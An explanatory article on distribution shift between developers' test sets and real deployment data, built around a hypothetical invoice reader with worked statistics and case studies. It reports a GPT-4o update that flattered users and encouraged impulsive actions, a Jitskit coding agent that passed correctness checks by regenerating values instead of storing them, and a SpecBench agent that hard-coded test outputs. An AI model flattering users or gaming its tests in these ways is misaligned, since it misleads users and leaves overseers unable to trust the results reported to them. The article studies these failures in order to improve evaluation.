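# Distribution shift between developers' test sets and real deployment data in AI systems

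## What a test score says about data the test did not include

Distribution shift is a difference between the data an organisation uses to test an AI system and the data the system receives in real use. The two can differ in how often each kind of input appears, or in which answer is correct for a given input. In either case, a score that accurately measures performance on the test data can be a poor predictor of performance in real use. Researchers had given this problem at least half a dozen names by 2012, when Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues tried to standardise the terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

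An invoice reader makes a convenient example. It takes a PDF or a page image and returns the supplier's name, the date, the total and so on. A software company, the developer, builds the reader and measures it on a test set, a fixed collection of invoices for which people have written down the correct answers, or labels. A customer, the operator, then runs it on whatever its own suppliers send. Those invoices are the deployment data, and the developer may never see one of them. Suppose the test set holds 2,000 invoices, of which 1,600 are digital files straight from accounting software and 400 are scans of paper, and the reader gets the total wrong on 64. (These figures are hypothetical, as are all the later ones for this reader.)

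### Scores and their error bars

The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, here 64 out of 2,000, or 3.2%. Whoever runs the test partly chooses what counts as wrong. In *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested eight AI models on invoices and receipts. After standardizing dates and spaces, they accepted a field only if it matched the label exactly. They counted a comma in place of a decimal point as wrong because it can matter a great deal in order processing.

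An error rate suits a field that every invoice has, but many invoices have no purchase-order number. For this field, the reader can return a wrong number or miss one that is on the page. Precision (P) is the share of returned numbers that are right. Recall (R) is the share of order numbers present that the reader returns correctly. If 500 invoices have an order number and the reader returns 450 numbers, 405 of them right, precision is 405/450, or 90%, and recall is 405/500, or 81%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), or about 85%.

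F1 is useful for ranking systems, but it hides the trade-off between precision and recall, which may matter to an operator. For extracting invoice dates, *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) reports a precision of 1.00 for a pattern-matching method and 0.89 for a language model, but the language model had the better recall, at 0.94. A firm that pays bills automatically would probably want the pattern-matching method, while a firm looking for overdue bills would probably want the language model.

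All of these numbers would be slightly different on another 2,000 invoices from the same source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population. For right-or-wrong scores, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. For the invoice reader's 3.2% error rate, that is √(0.032 × 0.968/2,000), or 0.39 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 2.4% to 4.0%. If the developer repeated the test many times with new invoices from that source, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true error rate for the source. Many published scores don't include a confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring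 models were not statistically significant.

The formula can give too narrow an interval even when the source stays the same. Invoices from one supplier share a layout, so the reader tends to get them all right or all wrong. As a result, 2,000 invoices from 50 suppliers hold less information than 2,000 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. The same factor would widen the interval here to roughly 0.9% to 5.5%.

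The usual confidence intervals are also unreliable for small groups of test items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items and found these intervals too narrow. Even at 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If an invoice-reading system handled 20 handwritten invoices without error, the usual formula would give an error rate of 0% with an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, would run up to 16%. This is a problem when each kind of document needs its own score. Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues (2025), in *Invoice Information Extraction*, sensibly advise separate results for digital and scanned files, handwriting, languages and unseen supplier layouts, but their own collection had 102 invoices to divide among these groups.

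None of these repairs accounts for the operator's invoices, because the interval describes only the source the developer drew from. A test set ten times as large, from the same source, would narrow the interval to between 3.0% and 3.4%, and the operator's error rate could still be 10%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, which requires a wider interval. Even that wider interval would apply only to invoices similar to those tested, and a handwritten bill from a village plumber is not similar to a PDF from accounting software.

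In the classic demonstration from image recognition, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They took images from the same website and a similar period, and reused the original labelling instructions. The accuracy of the model with the best score on the old set fell from 82.9% (interval 82.5 to 83.2) to 72.2% (71.3 to 73.1). Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images in the new set. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for about one point of the drop. Years of tuning on the old test set did not seem to be the cause either, because the later models, which had had the most opportunity for such tuning, lost slightly less accuracy than the early ones.

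A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) revised that explanation, tracing most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had controlled for image quality. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points unexplained. The other eight or so points came from a detail of selection that the replicators had carefully tried to hold constant, and neither confidence interval reflected it.

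### Three kinds of shift

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define a shift as any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct answer. They compare training data with deployment data, but their definitions also apply to a test set, which usually comes from the same source as the training data. It is useful to ask which part of the joint distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the correct answer for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. The operator's suppliers use more paper than the developer's did, so scans make up nearly half of the operator's invoices, compared with a fifth of the developer's. The correct total for each page is unchanged, but the invoice reader gets more of the pages it tends to misread.

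In label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x|y), stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift and reserve the term for problems in which the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose the document reader also sorts credit notes, which record a refund, from ordinary invoices. It recognises 90% of credit notes and mistakes 2% of invoices for them. In a test of 10,000 documents with 2,000 credit notes, it flags 1,800 correctly and 160 wrongly, a precision of 92%. The operator receives only 200 credit notes in 10,000 documents. The reader now flags 180 correctly and 196 wrongly, so precision drops to 48%, even though its accuracy on each kind of document hasn't changed. The overall error rate falls from 3.6% to about 2.2%, so an operator watching only that figure would think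 the reader had improved.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), which means the correct answer changes for the same input. The developer's labellers recorded the total including tax, but the operator needs the amount before tax for its ledger. The reader returns the same number from the same page, and that number is now wrong. Someone has to compare the labels to find the problem, because the pages have not changed. Labelling conventions can vary even within a single published collection. Berghaus and colleagues had to correct 14 samples in which the wording for one field varied between "total net worth" and "item net worth".

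Researchers disagree somewhat about how often these shifts occur alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y|x) were rarer, and considered them impossible to solve. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, assume that real shifts combine the two. The later view seems to fit invoices better, since a customer with older paperwork may well have its own bookkeeping rules too.

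### A gap on the first day, and drift afterwards

Any of these shifts can be present when the operator starts using the reader, or can develop over the following months. A first-day gap exists because the developer's data never resembled the operator's. Drift is a change in the deployment data over time, as suppliers change or a tax rule alters what belongs in a field. Moreno-Torres and colleagues name two main causes of shift, biased selection of the data and a changing environment. Biased selection produces a first-day gap, while a changing environment can produce either a first-day gap or drift, because they include differences between places as well as changes over time.

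An operator that compares each month's invoices with those from its first month can detect drift, but it will miss a gap between its data and the developer's test set that was there from the start, because the first month already contains it. Yashwant and colleagues recommend repeated tests on a fixed "canary" set to watch for drift. Such a set works well for detecting changes in the software, for instance after a model update, but it can't detect changes in incoming invoices because its own invoices stay the same. To find a gap that was there from the start, someone has to compare the operator's data with the developer's test set, preferably before deployment.

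### Splitting the gap

Sort the invoices into types, and number the types k. Let q_k be each type's share of the test set and p_k its share of the deployment data. Let e_k be the reader's error rate on that type in the test, and e′_k its error rate on that type in deployment. The overall test error is the sum of q_k e_k, the overall deployment error is the sum of p_k e′_k, and the difference splits in two:

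gap = Σ (p_k − q_k) e_k + Σ p_k (e′_k − e_k)

The first sum is the change in the error rate due to the changed mix of invoices, calculated with the error rates the developer measured. The second is the change due to the system doing better or worse on the same type of invoice. Demographers have split differences between two rates in this way since the 1950s. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the method by using the full description of each input instead of a handful of types.

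If a type is absent from the test, its q_k is zero and its e_k is unmeasured. Its two terms, p_k e_k and p_k (e′_k − e_k), add up to p_k e′_k, so the unknown e_k cancels. Cai and colleagues take a similar approach to the general case. They compare error rates only on inputs that both data sets share, and use a separate term for poor performance on rare or unseen inputs.

Suppose the operator also receives handwritten invoices and files that combine several invoices, and the developer had collected neither kind. The invoice reader's error rates on digital files and scans are the same in the operator's deployment as in the developer's test.

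| Type of invoice | Share of test | Share of deployment | Error rate | Points in test | Points in deployment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital file | 80% | 40% | 2% | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Scan | 20% | 45% | 8% | 1.6 | 3.6 | +2.0 |
| Handwritten or combined | 0% | 15% | 40% (deployment only) | 0 | 6.0 | +6.0 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 3.2 | 10.4 | +7.2 |

The error rate rises from 3.2% to 10.4%. The type the developer never tested accounts for 6.0 of the 7.2 added percentage points, and the changed mix of digital files and scans accounts for the other 1.2.

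Real error rates vary this much between collections. Berghaus and colleagues found that GPT-5 Chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, extracted 96.0% of fields correctly from clean synthetic invoices, 88.0% from scanned invoices and 69.2% from scanned receipts. The smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 96.3% on the clean invoices but only 53.9% on the receipts. A buyer who had seen only the clean-invoice results would have thought the two models about equal. Newer models have since overtaken both, and the collections differ in the fields they ask for as well as in image quality, so scanning does not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

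The second sum adds to the error rate if the operator's scans are also worse than the developer's. If the error rate on them is 14% instead of 8%, the second sum adds 0.45 × 6, or 2.7 points, and brings the total to 13.1%. With a type as broad as "scan", those points may come from covariate shift inside the type. The operator may simply have more phone photographs of crumpled paper, in which case a finer division would move the points into the first sum. It is therefore unsafe to attribute the second sum to concept shift, a change in outcomes for the same inputs, as Singh and colleagues do. Choosing the division takes knowledge of the documents, so an accounts clerk may be a better guide than a statistician. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* also recommends human intuition and expertise for finding the features on which models systematically fail.

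The overall error rate in deployment can also match the test result by luck. Another operator might receive 95% digital files and 5% handwritten invoices. Digital files would contribute 1.9 percentage points to its error rate and handwritten invoices 2.0, for a total of 3.9%, which is within the developer's confidence interval of 2.4% to 4.0%. Yet more than half of the errors would be on handwritten invoices, and the suppliers who send them would have four in ten misread.

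The first operator can predict only part of its 10.4% error rate from the developer's results. It can estimate its own shares p_k from a random sample of its files, then weight the developer's error rates by those shares instead of the test's. This works well for digital files and scans, which contribute 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.4 points. The developer has no error rates for the remaining 15%, which are handwritten and combined invoices. If the operator ignores them and scales up from the other types, it gets 4.4/0.85, or about 5.2%, half the true figure. If it instead allows for any error rate from 0% to 100% on them, the forecast runs from 4.4% to 19.4%, and it needs labels for some of them to narrow that range.

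## Two systems that passed their developers' tests

The developer of the invoice reader had not measured its error rate on handwritten invoices because nobody there had thought to collect any. Much larger organisations leave similar gaps in their tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chat model GPT-4o after good results in offline tests and a trial with users, but withdrew it within days because it agreed with people too readily. A year later, researchers at Berkeley described a coding agent that had stopped a database from storing its data. This made the database about six times faster, and it still passed every correctness check.

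### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updates a chat model by scoring its responses to prompts with several reward signals and training it to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Beyond flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

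The offline tests used fixed sets of prompts to measure the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, rather than the model encouraging a well-meaning user's bad idea. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one, and those with the new model seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

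The A/B test is the most instructive of these because its prompts came from real users, so unrealistic prompts can't explain why it missed the problem. The weakness was in what OpenAI measured. A sycophantic model can do well on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, because people often enjoy agreement. Thumbs ratings had also just become part of the training, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on what it had trained the model to obtain. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

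No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Without a test for sycophancy, the company had to weigh good results from its other tests against the unease of a few testers. It launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

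Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to a summary by The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found the new version too sycophantic and had warned against releasing it. The newspaper's investigation, which Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, also cites four employees who said users in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version daily. If the report is right, people inside the company had identified the fault but had no number to weigh against the growth in use.

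The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

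OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes the sycophancy measurement that had been missing. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies in a random sample fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These declines are roughly similar, which is some evidence that the fixed set resembled real use. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the improvement may partly reflect training the model to score well on the measure.

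### A database that stopped storing data

A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns the value when a program supplies that key. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a set of AI agents that writes such a store from scratch for one particular use. A person supplies "cards" that specify the hardware, the expected workload and the required properties. The agents then plan, write, test and revise the program over up to 50 rounds, and a version's speed counts only if the version passes the correctness checks.

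In one early run on YCSB, a standard database benchmark, the agent made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then its program's speed rose roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed. The program stored only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each read. These values matched the ones the benchmark had written, so the program passed.

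The store was fast because everything fit in memory. The paper's example specification has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and 8 GB of memory. The values alone would need 25 GB, so a store that keeps them must fetch many from disk, which is slow. The seeds need only 4 GB. A customer who put photographs or bank records into this store could not have got them back, because no formula can recreate them. The reviewer found the shortcut during development, so no customer lost anything. Ion Stoica, one of the paper's authors, later told the story at a conference, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*.

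Liu and colleagues found several variations of the shortcut. One program stored a single bit per key, 25 MB in all, made up every value on demand, and reported a 37-fold gain. To prevent the shortcut, they recommend adding hidden randomness to the values on each run, along with tests that restart the store or put its memory under pressure.

Testing with records of real use did not always prevent such shortcuts. In one experiment, the researchers used a record of requests to a photo service run by Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without Jitskit's additional agents. The program it wrote also stored a short prefix for each key and recalculated the value. The requests were real, but the test software had generated the values. In another experiment, which used a record from Meta, the test software had converted the keys into a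 dense run of whole numbers, and a Jitskit program used each key as a position in an array. That would fail for customers with other kinds of keys, such as text or scattered numbers. In both experiments, preparing real data for the test had introduced a regularity that an operator's data would probably lack.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Stoica and several of the same researchers later put the database into a general framework in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines the requirement gap as the difference between what the people responsible for a system want and the requirements they have written down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the developer assumes in testing and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not an AI model.) A developer normally holds the requirements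 and the assumed conditions fixed while revising the program, so further revision closes neither gap. Even a mathematical proof would establish only that the program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps in the database. The written requirements did not include preserving whatever values users supply, which is a requirement gap. The benchmark used predictable values, which is a model gap. Fixing either gap would leave the other in place.

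Whether this case shows a requirement gap is debatable. Jitskit's example specification already states that a read must return the last value written, and this program breaks that rule as soon as anyone writes an unpredictable value. In their catalogue of shortcuts, Liu and colleagues class this program's shortcut as overfitting to the workload and list mismatches with the specification separately. They also give a clearer example of a requirement gap, in which they specified a memory budget of 8 GB. The first workable program used all 8 GB while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test. Nobody had written that the program should leave some memory free, because any human engineer would have done so.

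The framework's third term, the evaluation gap, describes a test that accepts a program that breaks a written requirement under conditions the developer assumed. The GPT-4o update seems to fit this term best. The Model Spec contained the requirement, the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, and no test checked for it. There may also have been a model gap. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. This drift in the deployment data made sycophancy more dangerous.

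A model gap that concerns a system's inputs is the same thing as distribution shift. The database had covariate shift, because only the stored values changed. But a model gap can also involve conditions outside the inputs, such as when an external service limits how often a program may call it and the test version does not. Concept shift, as with the invoice totals that included tax, is closer to a requirement gap, because the developer's written instructions differ from what the operator wants.

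Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world, because a list of every relevant condition would be a model that might omit something. They allow exceptions for bounded tasks. For example, an 8-bit adder has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and a developer can specify the right answer for each one.

### How a suite comes to cover the expected cases

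Developers usually write tests from a specification, so the tests are likely to miss anything the specification omits. Developers also overlook cases that the specification does cover. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had coding agents write both programs and tests for them. The programs were correct, but the tests were incomplete. When the researchers planted 46 faults, a separate AI verifier that had not seen the agents' work detected more of them than the agents' own tests did. Using a verifier from another company did not improve detection further. A fresh reading of the specification therefore seems to have mattered more than a different model, although a fresh reader still can't test for something the specification omits.

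Testing requirements one at a time can also miss failures that appear only when they are combined. *SpecBench* (2026) measures coding agents on visible tests and then on held-out tests that combine features. In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The agent scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Such deliberate tricks were rare. Much more often, each feature worked in its own test but failed in combination with others. Similarly, each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself.

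Developers test on whatever data they have, such as public collections, files from earlier customers or generated data. Operators' data is often confidential. A hospital can't simply send its patients' records to every software company, and Tencent was unlikely to publish its users' photographs. A developer with a thousand customers may therefore test on data from a handful of them, or from none. Privacy explains less in GPT-4o's case, because OpenAI ran the service itself and had real users to test with.

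After release, a test suite grows when somebody notices a failure and writes a test for it. OpenAI built its sycophancy tests after the April withdrawal. Later that year, in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it introduced tests for emotional reliance, which it had already been researching in April. Jitskit speeds up this process with an auditor agent that reads the code every few rounds and adds a test for each shortcut it finds. However, Liu and colleagues report that ten audits missed a fault that corrupted 3 reads in 675 million, which the automatic correctness checks eventually caught.

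All of this depends on somebody noticing the failure. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and the flattery was easy to see, so OpenAI had the evidence within three days. An accounts department that pays a misread invoice may never find out, and if it does, it may correct the payment without telling the developer. The test suite then stays unchanged, and the next version passes it again. Developers can also search for unexpected failures before release. OpenAI found "calculator hacking" by replaying real conversations with a new model (see "Replaying real conversations before a chat model is released").

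### Testing in proportion to use

Software engineers have long had a partial remedy, the operational profile, which John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists the operations a system performs and the probability of each in real use. To build one, the developer identifies the types of customer, then the users and the functions they need, and finally each operation's share of use. The developer then tests the operations in those proportions, so the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use. Identifying the users can also expose a mismatch like the one in Lorica's example, where only trained nurses have tried a medical device meant for patients.

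For the first operator in the invoice example, a profile would divide 2,000 test invoices into 800 digital files, 900 scans and 300 handwritten or combined ones. The test shares q_k would then equal the deployment shares p_k, which would remove the part of the gap due to a changed mix. The developer would also have to find the 300 handwritten or combined invoices, and would learn about their 40% error rate before the customer did. A different operator would need a different profile, and every profile goes out of date as use changes.

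The database exposes a more basic limitation of operational profiles, which is that they reproduce only the properties somebody has chosen to describe. Jitskit's workload card is effectively an operational profile. The example in the paper specifies half reads and half writes, with some keys far more popular than others, and gives the size of each value. It does not mention whether the values are predictable, because nobody had thought to list that property. A sample of an operator's actual records also contains the properties that nobody thought of, which is a strong reason to prefer real records to a description of them.

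### Where hand-written suites do better

Hand-written tests are cheap to repeat. Jitskit's fixed checks can run on every version of a program, and one full run of 50 rounds took less than 12 hours and cost $79. Krentsel and colleagues describe real-world evaluation as the most faithful method, but costly, slow, and limited to the situations that arise during the observation. They suggest using cheap tests to reject bad candidates early, then testing on recorded real workloads, and finally releasing to a small group of users.

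A fixed test suite also lets developers compare versions. When GPT-4o and gpt-5-main answer the same messages, a difference in their scores can't come from a change in what users asked. The comparison is useful only while the tests are hard enough. OpenAI reported that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, and that the set no longer gave a useful signal.

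For rare and severe failures, a hand-written suite can be much better than a sample of ordinary use. Jitskit's fixed suite includes five crash-recovery tests, whereas half a minute of normal traffic would almost never include a crash. In an account of its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample would need about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including one, and about 10 million to collect a thousand. The company instead tested its model on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health, and its automated graders judged 92% of the responses acceptable. This result is valuable for understanding how the model behaves in a crisis, but it isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT gives a bad answer, because the conversations were deliberately difficult.

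### What a sample of real use would have exposed

The existing check would have exposed the database's shortcut if it had been run on a small sample of a customer's data. The program could not have calculated real records from their keys, so the comparison would have failed almost immediately. As the Tencent experiment shows, the sample would have needed to include the stored values as well as the requests. It would not have exposed every fault in these programs. Liu and colleagues found that none of Jitskit's stores reclaimed the space taken up by old data, because nothing filled up during a 30-second test, and replaying real records for 30 seconds would have missed that fault too.

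OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o already sampled real use, and the results were favourable. OpenAI also needed a new measure that scored replies for sycophancy instead of whether users liked them. The later GPT-5 results suggest that a random sample of replies is enough to track sycophancy once such a measure exists. Someone still has to devise the measure, and reading a random sample before deciding what to count can help. The expert testers' unease was the best clue OpenAI had before the release, and a few hundred conversations from the A/B test might have given the testers the evidence to quantify it.

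## Document readers on unfamiliar archives, layouts and scans

The 40% error rate on handwritten invoices in the running example was hypothetical, but researchers have measured error rates that high on real documents. Different experiments changed the documents' source, their layout, their length, or how they were scanned or photographed. Some errors are reading errors, in which the system gets the characters wrong by misreading a digit, skipping a line or inventing one. Others are interpretation errors, in which it has the right characters but gives them the wrong meaning, for example by returning the delivery date as the invoice date. A better scanner may reduce reading errors, but it won't help much with interpretation errors.

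### Tobacco files as the standard test

For years, researchers tested document classifiers, which sort pages into types such as letters and invoices, on a collection called RVL-CDIP. It holds 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, with 320,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. All the pages became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and none is later than 2006. By 2022, published accuracies on the test pages had passed 95%, but apparently nobody had published results for the same models on documents from other sources.

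For *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022), Larson, Lim and colleagues searched the web and DocumentCloud, a public archive with many government records, for other documents of the same types. They found 1,002, covering 12 of the 16 categories. Almost none concerned tobacco, and many were less than ten years old. The researchers included only clear-cut examples and followed the original collection's labelling, which classes a handwritten letter as handwritten, not as a letter. They then used the documents to test six models trained on the tobacco files.

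Larson and colleagues found that the most accurate model in their tests, DiT, fell from 93.3% on the old test to 78.6% on the new documents. VGG-16, an older image-recognition network, fell from 90.5% to 66.8%. LayoutLMv2, which uses the words on the page as well as its appearance, had the best published accuracy of the six models, 95.3%, but came last on the new documents with 55.6%. Part of that gap may be due to text recognition, because Larson and colleagues used a free program where the model's developers had used a commercial one. They measured only 88.7% for LayoutLMv2 even on the old test.

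The new documents in this experiment differed from the old ones in several ways besides their source. Most were digital files that had never been on paper, so the models might have done worse only because they had come to depend on the noise of old scanners. Larson and colleagues tested this by adding artificial scanner noise to the new documents, which should have raised accuracy if the explanation was right. Accuracy changed by less than two points for five models and fell by another eight points for DiT.

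Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the models doing worse on documents of the same type, not from a different mix of types. The old test has roughly equal numbers of each type, whereas résumés and handwritten pages make up more than a third of the new documents. But even when every type counts equally, DiT's accuracy on the new documents is only 80.5%.

The size of the drop varied widely between document types. All six models recognised more than 92% of scientific publications, but none recognised more than 41% of specifications. Some of that difference may be concept shift, because Larson and colleagues had no written descriptions of the original categories and had to infer from examples what the tobacco labellers had meant by "specification". On invoices, DiT was right 86% of the time and LayoutLMv2 only 33%. With only 57 invoices, the Wilson interval for DiT's figure is about 75%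 to 93%.

These are mostly errors of interpretation. The models receive each page as an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is too coarse for small print, and all except LayoutLMv2 rely only on the page's general appearance. They may classify an invoice as a form or a letter if it doesn't look like a tobacco company's invoice.

Sending low-confidence pages to a person is a less reliable way to catch such errors when the documents differ from those in the developer's test set. Larson and colleagues collected another 3,415 documents that belong in none of the 16 categories, such as sheet music and timelines, and measured how well a model's confidence separated these from documents that did belong. They used a score (AUC) that is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. DiT scored 0.894 when the documents that belonged were tobacco files, but only 0.728 when they were the newer documents.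 It was often no more confident about a valid modern letter than about a page of music. A confidence threshold set on the developer's test set would therefore either send many valid pages to a person or let through many documents that fit none of the categories.

### Templates shared between training and test data

A test set can also be too easy because it resembles the training data too closely. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023) examined this problem at the bank BNP Paribas in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, after finding that scores on public tests were hard to repeat on business documents. One of those tests is SROIE, a set of 1,000 scanned receipts from which a model must extract the business's name and address, the date and the total. Receipts from one business share a layout, a name and an address, so a model trained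 on some of them could memorize the address instead of finding it on the page. SROIE's official split put receipts from the same business in both the training and the test data, and 75% of the test receipts had a template that also appeared in the training data. The most common template accounted for 76 receipts.

Laatiri and colleagues split the receipts again so that no business appeared in both the training and test sets, then retrained 14 models. The average F1 score fell from 94.34 to 85.60. (The paper's conclusion gives averages of 96.38 and 88.78, a similar drop, but its results for individual models match the first pair.) A little of the drop may have occurred because the new test set contains different receipts, which could be harder.

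Removing the overlap also changed the ranking. The largest version of LayoutLMv2 led on the official test with 96.55 but scored 87.98 on the new one, behind a smaller model, LiLT, at 89.38. Among the smaller versions, models that used only the text lost 10.5 points on average, while those that also used word positions or the image lost 7.5. This may be because the second group had learned where totals usually appear on receipts.

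Only the layout changed here. The models labelled words that a text-recognition step had already supplied, so their errors were again in interpreting the text. BERT, a language model that uses only the text, fell from 93% to 86% in recall and from 92% to 77% in precision. It still found most of the right words, but it also wrongly labelled many others as names, addresses, dates or totals.

The overlap in FUNSD, a similar test made of scanned forms, was much smaller. Laatiri and colleagues counted two forms as sharing a template if at least 70% of their printed questions matched, and found that 8 of the 50 test forms had a match in the training data. After they removed the overlap, text-only models lost 3.5 points and the others only 0.5. Overlap therefore doesn't badly inflate scores on every public test, but a developer has to compare the training and test documents to know whether it does.

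### Testing on vendors held out of training

Palm, Winther and Laws (2017), in *CloudScan*, had already made the same comparison for invoices, on a much larger scale. CloudScan was an invoice reader sold by Tradeshift, which employed one of the three authors. Palm and colleagues used 326,471 invoices from 8,911 senders, along with the values customers had accepted or corrected after CloudScan read them. They compared Tradeshift's model at the time with a new recurrent neural network that could take the whole invoice into account.

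They split the data in two ways. In the first split, they assigned invoices at random to the training, validation and test sets, so most senders appeared in all three. In the second, they assigned senders at random and kept all of each sender's invoices in the same set. No sender in the test set had invoices in the training set, and since each sender normally has its own layout, the model was tested on unfamiliar layouts.

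The old and new models had nearly equal F1 scores on familiar senders (0.887 and 0.891), but the new model did better on unfamiliar ones, scoring 0.840 against 0.788. A test on a random split would have made the new model look hardly worth adopting, even though it was clearly better for a new customer.

Performance fell much more on some fields than on others. The old model's F1 for the total fell from 0.927 to 0.840, but for the order number it fell from 0.776 to 0.433, mainly because the model found only 29% of the order numbers instead of 66%. Suppliers probably vary more in how they present an order number than a total, and the software could also check whether the amounts on an invoice added up. The currency score rose slightly, which may only reflect which senders happened to be in the test set.

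To separate the causes of error, Palm and colleagues replaced the model's labels with the correct ones and ran the rest of the system as usual, which then scored 0.925. The remaining errors came mostly from text recognition and from customers' saved values that didn't match the page. Text recognition worked the same way for familiar and unfamiliar senders, so the extra errors on unfamiliar senders probably came almost entirely from interpretation.

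The score that applies depends on the operator. Palm and colleagues regarded the second score as what a new customer would get on first use. But a new customer will usually have a few suppliers that the developer already knows, such as a large telephone company, so the customer's result should fall between the two scores. It should move towards the first as the developer trains the system on the customer's corrections.

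Holding out suppliers is easy, because the developer only needs to know who sent each invoice, but the test may then cover few independent layouts. With 2,000 invoices from 50 suppliers, holding out a fifth of the suppliers puts only ten in the test set. The developer can instead divide the suppliers into five groups and train five times, each time leaving out a different group and testing on it, so that every supplier is tested once as unfamiliar.

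Even so, all of CloudScan's held-out senders were suppliers of Tradeshift's existing customers, so the second test changed the layout but not the source. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the insurer John Hancock, shows how much a test can miss when its data come from the same source as the training data. The team generated 3,748 images of bank cheques, trained small open models on 2,998 of them, and tested on the other 750, which had different names, amounts, dates and backgrounds. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached an F1 of 0.983 on the test, ahead of every commercial system they tried.

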